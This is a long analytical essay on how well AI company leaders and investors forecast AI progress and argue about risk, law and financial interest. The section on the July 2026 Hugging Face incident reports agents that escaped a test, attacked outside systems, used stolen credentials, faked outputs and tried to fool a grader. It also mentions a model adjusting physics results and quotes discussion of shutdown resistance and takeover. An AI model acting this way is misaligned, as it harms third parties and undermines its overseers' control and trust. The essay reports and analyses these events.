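In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, judged this mostly false, but noted that AI's abilities are so uneven that the prediction is hard to evaluate. At the end of 2025 the best models still failed more than half of the FrontierMath benchmark. Nine months later they could solve nearly all of it, and had also solved problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. Musk's prediction was arguably about a year early for mathematics, but there is no agreed measure of intelligence as a whole.

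Musk sounded more certain in 2025. He said superintelligence, by which he meant an AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". That forecast will be wrong if any human is still better than AI at any task at the end of 2026, so it is much riskier than his earlier forecast, which he had just missed or was about to miss.

Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars have a longer record. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. In April 2019 he was "very confident" that there would be "autonomous robotaxis from Tesla next year", though not everywhere, because of regulation. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Gary Marcus nominates the 2019 forecast for his imaginary museum of failed predictions. Musk made similar forecasts in most later years.

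Tesla first carried paying passengers in robotaxis in June 2025, in part of Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began offering some rides there without one in January 2026. Musk had allowed about 20 months at most, but even the supervised service took 74, almost four times as long. Todd's correction would have failed here. Musk's record on cars is a reason to expect longer delays for any forecast that depends on the physical world. Driving may be a special case, since a car has to cope with rain, roadworks and regulators, and a mistake can kill someone, but AI that runs hospitals or power grids would face similar obstacles.

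### Schmidt's two forecasts, and the investors

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who now invests in AI companies, made two forecasts in 2025 that turned out very differently. In April he predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. A year later most programmers still had jobs, though many had stopped typing much code. Schmidt also thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, who dates it to July 2025.

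On 19 July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the next morning. Hundreds more open problems had been resolved by October. Schmidt's forecast was almost exactly right, while over 1,000 AI researchers had been wrong by decades on the same question.

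The same man correctly predicted what AI would be able to do but misjudged its effect on a profession. Amodei's and Altman's forecasts show traces of the same pattern. Only one laboratory has to produce a new ability for it to exist, but a change in employment also depends on thousands of managers, contracts and old computer systems, which a lab head knows little more about than anyone else.

Few other investors have made forecasts that can be checked. In late 2024, Marc Andreessen said on his firm's podcast that the leading models seemed to be reaching the same ceiling. Within weeks, a new OpenAI model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Andreessen's remark looks badly timed, but he gave no date or measure, and he may have meant only the models then on sale. In August 2025, David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had proved wrong and that the leading models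 were clustering around similar performance. This was mainly a judgment about the past. It is too early to judge Vinod Khosla's forecast that AI will be able to do most of the work in most jobs by about 2030.

This record is too thin to show whether investors forecast AI progress well or badly, especially those who expected progress to level off. They have made fewer predictions with dates, so fewer of theirs could be proved wrong. Sceptics who do give dates also have a mixed record. Marcus was badly wrong about mathematics, but he correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

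### Why public ledgers look harsher

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By its August 2026 issue, it had settled five of twelve forecasts, with one hit and four misses. The misses were Amodei's 90% forecast, Altman's forecast about agents, Musk's forecast of superhuman AI, and a 2016 claim by the researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The tally of settled forecasts was the same in the September issue. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that none of five bold predictions had clearly come true, and attributed the pattern to people who profit from excitement about AI.

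Such a ledger counts a forecast as missed whether the event comes three months late or never. Suppose a lab head predicts that ten events will happen within six months, and they all happen after nine to 15 months. The ledger would show ten misses. By Todd's standard, the lab head would be a good forecaster who was slightly too optimistic. The ledgers' results are therefore close to what we would expect if Todd is right.

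Which standard to use depends on the decision. A legislator who wants safety rules in place before a new ability arrives loses little if a lab head's forecast leads them to act a year early, but a student who drops out of a programming course because of a forecast that the job will vanish by spring may lose a great deal.

The websites' choice of entries makes the forecasting record look even worse. Extreme predictions get repeated, and people who make them are more likely to be wrong, like the economists who had the most correct extreme forecasts but the worst overall accuracy. jessicata found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but acknowledged that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is the most selective, since it lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open,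 so no forecaster could do well in it.

The sample is also tiny. AI Forecast Ledger has settled only three forecasts by technology leaders, and someone whose forecasts came true half the time would miss three in a row one time in eight. A fairer record would choose a list of executives and investors before anyone knew the results, include every dated prediction they made in a given year, and note how late each predicted event was.

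### Whether inside knowledge explains the leaders' record

Other people who expected rapid progress but didn't run AI labs forecast it about as well. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the accuracy of 421 people's survey forecasts of AI progress during 2025. Most had joined through a newsletter or social media, and of those with experience in AI, 80% had five years or less. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were a little too high for one programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

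*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, as company leaders did. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue for September 2026 by a wide margin.

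The lab heads' record seems to come in good part from taking the trend seriously, which anyone with public data could do. Inside information may have helped them with details, such as when a particular product would be ready, but Amodei was still wrong about his own company's code.

### From speed to danger

A good record of forecasting how fast AI will progress is relevant to judging its danger, because many arguments for concern depend on how soon AI will gain certain abilities and how little time that leaves to prepare. People who dismissed Amodei's timelines in 2025 now have reason to take his next ones more seriously, but much less reason to adopt his view of whether the resulting systems would escape human control.

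Respondents to Epoch AI's survey forecast progress on FrontierMath accurately, but their forecasts about risk and public concern had mixed results. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so for models acting on their own, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance to an increase for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, largely because they hadn't expected models to give non-experts much useful help, but OpenAI raised that rating too. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true figure. Three quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%, which their scores for 2025 can't confirm or refute.

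There is the same gap in what researchers know about AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much their accuracy drops on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won an election. Most questions about catastrophe are also conditional, since the answer depends on what companies and governments do first.

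Forecasters can also be right about the speed of progress without having good judgment. Like Denrell and Fang's excitable forecasters, a founder who predicts rapid progress every year, from temperament or because it helps to raise money, will be right whenever progress is rapid. A forecast that suits a company can still be true, but a correct forecast of a slowdown, or of a specific surprise, like Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, would be better evidence of judgment.

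Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would probably arrive that year. jessicata marked this as likely false. In September 2026 Amodei worried that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. He gave a deadline between March and September 2027 and a rough damage estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars, but no probability. If no such attack happens, he could also say that warnings like his led companies to tighten their security, which would be hard to disprove.

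## Their statements on danger, science and law compared with the specialist evidence

Specialists can examine technology leaders' arguments and factual claims immediately, whereas their forecasts usually can't be checked until the predicted date. The five statements below date from 2023 to 2025, and later events have also tested several of them. One came from a lab head warning of danger, one from a founder who had left his company, and three from investors who thought that worries about AI, or the laws meant to address them, went too far.

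### Andreessen's "category error"

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it treats AI as a kind of thing it isn't. He reasoned that animals have goals because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival. He described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He concluded that AI has no goals and so can't decide to kill anyone.

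Shin (2023) reported that Andreessen wrote the 7,000-word essay because he thought the world had gone hysterical about AI. Andreessen knows software well but has never been an AI researcher.

His argument is weak where it infers that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. Bengio answered the same objection that month in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, pointing out that most reinforcement learning systems already have goals. These systems receive a numerical reward when they do well, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned it. A chess program trained this way will look for another route to checkmate when its opponent blocks the first, although it isn't alive and has no ill will. Bengio added that even a virus, the least intelligent entity of all, could destroy humanity.

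A month later he told the US Senate why a harmless-looking goal could still be dangerous. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Most goals are also harder to reach if the system is switched off, so a capable enough system might resist a shutdown even if nobody had given it the goal of preserving itself.

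Bengio's FAQ also gives a formula that shows how much of the danger Andreessen's argument would remove if it were correct. It uses four probabilities:

- P_A: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford;
- P_B: if so, someone tells such a system to do something catastrophic;
- P_C: if so, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
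- P_D: existing defences protect humanity anyway.

The risk is P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D). If P_A, P_B, P_C and P_D were 50%, 40%, 30% and 90%, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.1, or 2.9%. If AI could never pursue goals of its own, P_C would be zero, but the risk would fall only to 2% because people could still misuse AI. Andreessen accepted later in his essay that AI would help criminals and terrorists. He thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could cope, which amounts to a high value for P_D, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

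His better objection was that the people warning about AI had not given a testable hypothesis or explained how anyone would know that danger was getting close. This was fair in 2023, when most discussion was about systems that didn't exist yet.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion added

Events in July 2026 provided something close to a test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages.

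In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks. They wrongly inferred that an automated grader would read their records and reject the answer, so they spent days working on ways to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they already had.

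The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the grader worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the grader. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server" and that Hugging Face's systems were outside that permission. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board joined in. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

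The agents did not need to be alive or malicious to do this. They pursued an outcome, tried other routes when one was blocked, and went beyond what anyone had authorised. The risk argument means no more than this by goal-directed behaviour. They also showed little of the survival drive that Andreessen thought a system would need to be dangerous. Some agreed to end their own runs early, or to ruin their own chance of success, to gain information for the others. This also fits poorly with Bengio's main scenario, in which a system protects itself, though agents that cooperate so readily could be dangerous in a different way.

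Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, disputes the usual account of the incident in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and says talk of autonomy or intent helps the company avoid responsibility. Lawfare likewise criticised OpenAI for not describing the failure as negligence or a badly configured test environment.

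Khlaaf is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the attack. Weak isolation explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they then attacked Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives a more complete explanation: training had rewarded success at tasks, and the agents pursued it in ways their makers hadn't intended. Accepting this explanation doesn't rule out holding OpenAI responsible.

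Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked outputs, but these were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the grader. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a shorter summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Hugging Face also shut the agents out, although most of the important ones had already stopped running by then, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

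Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion: according to Platformer, she felt that the incident was more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. She was judging how closely it resembled a takeover, not how likely one is. A reader who commented on the forum post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* interpreted her view more narrowly. According to this reader, Cotra expects that within six months agents will be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that run inside a company without its control, but she isn't predicting a takeover by then.

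The incident refutes Andreessen's argument that AI is not a danger because it isn't alive. He may still be right that AI will never kill humanity, but if so, it will be because people kept control of it or because its abilities or aims stayed limited.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Dario Amodei gave his best-known early warning on 25 July 2023, at the same Senate hearing as Bengio. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that AI systems could already supply some of the specialised knowledge needed for a biological attack, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, to between July 2025 and July 2026, he saw "a substantial risk" that they could supply all of it unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place. Many more people would then have the technical ability to attempt a large-scale attack.

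Amodei's background is in biophysics rather than biosecurity, and he relied on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with specialists. He only outlined its results and offered senators a private briefing, which was reasonable given the subject but meant the public couldn't check the results. Bengio, who didn't run an AI company, raised the same danger at the hearing.

Amodei left out the condition about safeguards when he spoke, judging by the quotation in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported the warning as a fear that people could use AI to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". A reader of that article could easily have mistaken a conditional warning about knowledge for a prediction that people would make weapons.

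The first large evaluations found little benefit from using chatbots. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 100 people, half with doctorates in biology and half students, in which access to GPT-4 improved answers slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND reported that month that teams planning a mock attack did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. Both results are consistent with what Amodei had said about the systems of 2023.

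By 2025 the models had improved a great deal. The nonprofit SecureBio and other researchers published a test of practical virology knowledge on which OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. In May Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training. In the company's own trial, plans written by people using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those by people with only the internet.

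The strongest evidence against the warning is a laboratory study from the summer of 2025, in which the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of virology-related tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and months of practice, which an AI model can't supply by answering questions.

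AI seems to have closed much of the gap in written knowledge at about the time Amodei expected, but its help in the laboratory was still small at the start of the period he gave. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the much stronger models of 2026 may do better. Anthropic's results deserve some extra caution because the company was testing its chief executive's warning on its own product, but the SecureBio test points in the same direction.

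Amodei warned about what would happen without safeguards, and the main developers have introduced some, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. Researchers can test his claim more directly by giving supervised volunteers a model with its safeguards removed and comparing their laboratory work with that of a control group. Even a good trial would be hard to score, because Amodei used the word "substantial", which could mean 5% or 50%.

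### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

AI models are often called black boxes because even their makers can't fully explain how they produce an answer. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, not on rules that programmers wrote line by line. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what those numbers do.

In 2023 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told the US president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", referring to the difficulty of understanding how AI models reach their answers. It later repeated the claim to the British Parliament, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds It. The firm added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, whose numbers anyone can download. But a person can read every number in a model without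 knowing what any of them contributes to an answer.

Interpretability researchers at leading labs, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, rejected the claim outright. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz had signed the letter to the president with several technologists, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack. In June 2024 Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that the statement about the black box was false.

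The claim reflected some real progress. In October 2023, a month before the letter, Anthropic's researchers had separated the activity of a very small model into thousands of patterns, many of which people could understand. The following year they extended the method to one of the company's commercial models. In March 2025, however, they reported that their newer technique for tracing how a model reached an answer gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Amodei wrote the next month that people outside the field were often surprised and alarmed to learn how little developers understood the systems they had built.

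The Hugging Face investigation shows that the black-box problem still mattered in 2026. Wijk and colleagues had to infer the agents' motives mainly from what the agents had written. They could not explain, for example, why the agents seemed to assume that a grader would ignore their written reasoning. They relied on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the enormous transcripts, and said they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They spent only six days at OpenAI and could not query the main model, so their report doesn't show the best that interpretability researchers could do. But if anyone had resolved the black-box problem in 2023, OpenAI could have given them a far more direct way to check the agents' motives.

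### Kalanick and "vibe physics"

On 11 July 2025 Travis Kalanick, co-founder and former chief executive of Uber, told the investors' podcast *All-In* that he would question ChatGPT and Grok up to the edge of what is known in quantum physics and then look for something new. He called this "vibe physics", after "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. According to Gizmodo's *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Is Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries*, he said he had got "pretty damn close to some interesting breakthroughs".

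Landymore pointed out in *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He’s Losing It* that Kalanick had dropped out of college. People without a degree can still make discoveries, but it is harder for them to know whether a chatbot's idea is original, already known or wrong. Angela Collier, a physicist who makes videos about science, ridiculed Kalanick's remarks, but he had given no equation or prediction that a physicist could check.

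Some of his critics also went too far. Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s AI Psychosis* said chatbots could not make new discoveries in quantum physics because they only rehashed their training data, a confident claim that did not hold up for long.

In February 2026 a group that included the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger published a result about gluons, the particles that hold the parts of atomic nuclei together. The group showed that a kind of gluon interaction physicists had generally assumed to be impossible can occur under particular conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed the general formula, another OpenAI model had found a proof, and the physicists checked it. AI has since resolved the Jacobian conjecture and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics.

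Matthew Schwartz, another Harvard physicist, supervised Anthropic's Claude through a particle physics calculation and published the result. He found that Claude worked very quickly but sometimes adjusted its results to look right, which he noticed because he knew the subject. In March 2026 he told young physicists that "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*).

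Kalanick was therefore closer than Gizmodo to being right about where AI was heading, but this is not evidence that he was near a breakthrough himself. The physicists who got results with AI chose a precise problem and had a way to recognise wrong answers, and Kalanick described neither.

### Jail and start-ups in the fight over SB 1047

Investors made more specific claims about SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether the models could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener compared the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story*,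 with AI safety experts on one side and leading venture capitalists on the other.

Y Combinator warned that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify certain facts about their models under penalty of perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* explains that a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, though one who lied to the state might have. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, leaving the bill with no criminal penalties.

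Opponents also exaggerated what developers would have to show. Andreessen Horowitz said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed dangers, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said they would have to "guarantee" it. Lovely's *Lies and deception* compared the firm's claim with the bill, which required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The August amendments lowered the standard to "reasonable care", which courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases.

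The thresholds make it unlikely that the bill would have crushed most start-ups directly. The main duties would have applied only once a founder spent $100 million on a single training run, which is 200 times the $500,000 that Y Combinator usually invests in a company. A company that adapted somebody else's large model would have become responsible for its own version only if it spent at least $10 million on further training.

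A start-up could still have suffered indirectly. Many small companies build on large models that others give away, and a developer such as Meta might have stopped releasing its models if it remained liable for how others used them. Opponents also feared that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would end open release, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Wiener replied that this duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, which answers the concern about shutdown but not the one about liability.

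Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports another reasonable objection. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, said that developers could not possibly know before training whether a model would have hazardous abilities. Amodei had made a similar point to the Senate a year earlier, writing that it was hard to know everything a system might do wrong without releasing it widely. The bill's weaker standard of reasonable care reduced this problem but didn't remove it, because a court would still have had to decide how much foresight was reasonable in a very young science.

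Investors were not the only opponents of California Senate Bill 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, argued that the bill gave too much attention to hypothetical extreme risks and depended on safety standards that did not yet exist. Wiener disputed several of her factual claims in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), but informed people can disagree about whether a state should legislate before such standards exist.

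The bill's supporters also overstated some things. Wiener wrote that it did not apply to start-ups, which was true of nearly all of them, but not of one with enough money to train a $100 million model. Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of "outright lies". The firm's claim about proof was false, but it was a lie only if the firm knew that. Y Combinator overlooked the same distinction between a false statement and a lie when it warned about jail.

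In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, a16z (2024) made a more defensible case, calling his aim of protecting Californians laudable but predicting that the bill would hinder investment and create arbitrary obstacles. This prediction can't be checked because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His first objection is nearly the opposite of the complaint about start-ups, because a law that met his objection would have covered more small companies. After the veto, Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the bill would have protected the public from AI-assisted attacks. This claim can't be checked either, and a duty to test and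 plan doesn't guarantee protection.

### What separated the sounder statements from the others

These five statements became famous partly because people disputed them, so they are not enough to tell whether investors are generally less reliable than lab heads. Listeners can still use them to learn what to look for.

Specific statements were easier to check, but they weren't always more accurate. Y Combinator's warning about jail was specific, and anyone could find the error in it by reading the bill and the definition of perjury. Kalanick's claim was so vague that nobody could confirm or refute it. Amodei named a field, a period and a condition, which let other people design tests relevant to his warning.

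A source is most useful when listeners can read it. The text of SB 1047 was public throughout the dispute, so opponents who described it wrongly had little excuse. Amodei had a good reason to withhold the details of his biology study, but senators had to take much of it on trust until other researchers published their own studies.

Consulting specialists works only if they know the particular question. Amodei's study involved people who worked on biosecurity. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, signed the letter about black boxes, yet it contained a claim that interpretability researchers recognised as false. His signature may have made the letter more misleading, because readers would have assumed that he had checked the science.

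Casado and Carmack deserve some credit for admitting the error, although they did so seven months after the president received the letter. Bengio set a better example. After seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, he publicly changed his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between five and 20, and explained why. Revisions like this are easier for someone who has said beforehand what evidence would change his mind. Andreessen rightly asked his opponents to name such evidence, but in his essay he named none that would persuade him that an AI system had goals.

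## How far financial interest should change the weight of their statements

Most of the technology leaders who speak about AI risk stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on what governments and investors conclude about it. Alvin Goldman listed interests among the things a layperson can check about an expert, but a layperson who finds an interest still doesn't know how much to discount what the expert says. The calls to slow AI development in the autumn of 2026 are a useful case because Dario Amodei made the first of them about ten weeks before his company's shares began trading.

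### The calls to slow down

The idea already had support inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not ask for one to begin.

Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September and set out three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training. He thought a pause had made little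 sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI on such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Parekh also counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters, although Nadella had sounded unworried in 2023. Jensen Huang had dissented two days before the essay came out.

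On 30 November Amodei published a second part outlining a law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test it. The law would also require evaluators inside the companies. Anyone with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, and the government could block training or release if safety had not kept up. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

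David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, answered the September essay within a day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He thought product liability should discipline AI companies, without any system of government approval. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Axios reported in December that he had also called the November plan regulatory capture.

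### Three accusations

Critics accuse the leaders who warn about AI of advertising their products, distracting people from present harms and shutting out rivals. A speaker could be guilty of one of these without being guilty of the others.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI work as advertising. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Customers will infer that such a technology can also handle everyday tasks like email. He accepts that the danger may be real and says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a more theoretical argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial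 General Intelligence*, using the term "deep hype" for promises of transformation set so far in the future that nobody can check them. He argues that talk of existential risk also lets investors present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives distract from existing harms by talking about harm that hasn't happened yet. He presents this as a new alternative to the method of American tobacco executives, who from 1953 answered evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary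 rules that the industry had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits others. Companies and governments that disliked the AI Act had ordinary commercial reasons to weaken it and didn't need a story about extinction. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

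He also accuses executives of claiming that only they, as the makers of AI, can control it. This leads to Sacks's accusation that companies call for safety rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to all three in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts with no ties to big companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". He calls the accusations clearly false. He has good evidence against a conspiracy, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he thinks.

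### Whether people without a stake are as worried

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

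These figures show that many people outside the companies are worried, but Alexander doesn't compare their answers with those of insiders, so the figures don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned." An academic without a company job may still have industry funding or hope for an industry salary.

The exact share also depends on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey as the fourth in a series. In the third, from 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Alexander gives a single figure for 2024 and doesn't say which wording produced it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 questions and described the critics of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to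 humanity's existence. People who run surveys can also be committed to a cause, though that is different from having a financial stake, and readers can examine the questions themselves.

The researchers' answers are also opinions, and not very reliable ones. They appear to come from the same survey whose respondents were wrong by decades about AI and mathematics, a subject much closer to their work than human extinction. The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry about AI, but rather weak evidence of how large the danger is.

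Support for slowing down also extends beyond the companies that proposed it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Alexander then turns to famous individuals and wrongly states that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander himself mentions when he describes Hinton's resignation. The error does little harm to his argument, because someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn people is probably more credible than someone who never had the job.

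Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and that some of the field's best-known researchers supported his warning of extinction. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

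Resignations like these are convincing evidence that the people who resigned mean what they say, but poor evidence of how common their belief is. Employees who aren't worried have no reason to resign in protest, and those who leave for a better salary don't issue statements saying they weren't worried.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

Amodei's early record is the strongest part of Alexander's case. On 27 October 2013, when he had no job in technology, he took part in a discussion of how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety and hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. He also hired an adviser that year who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

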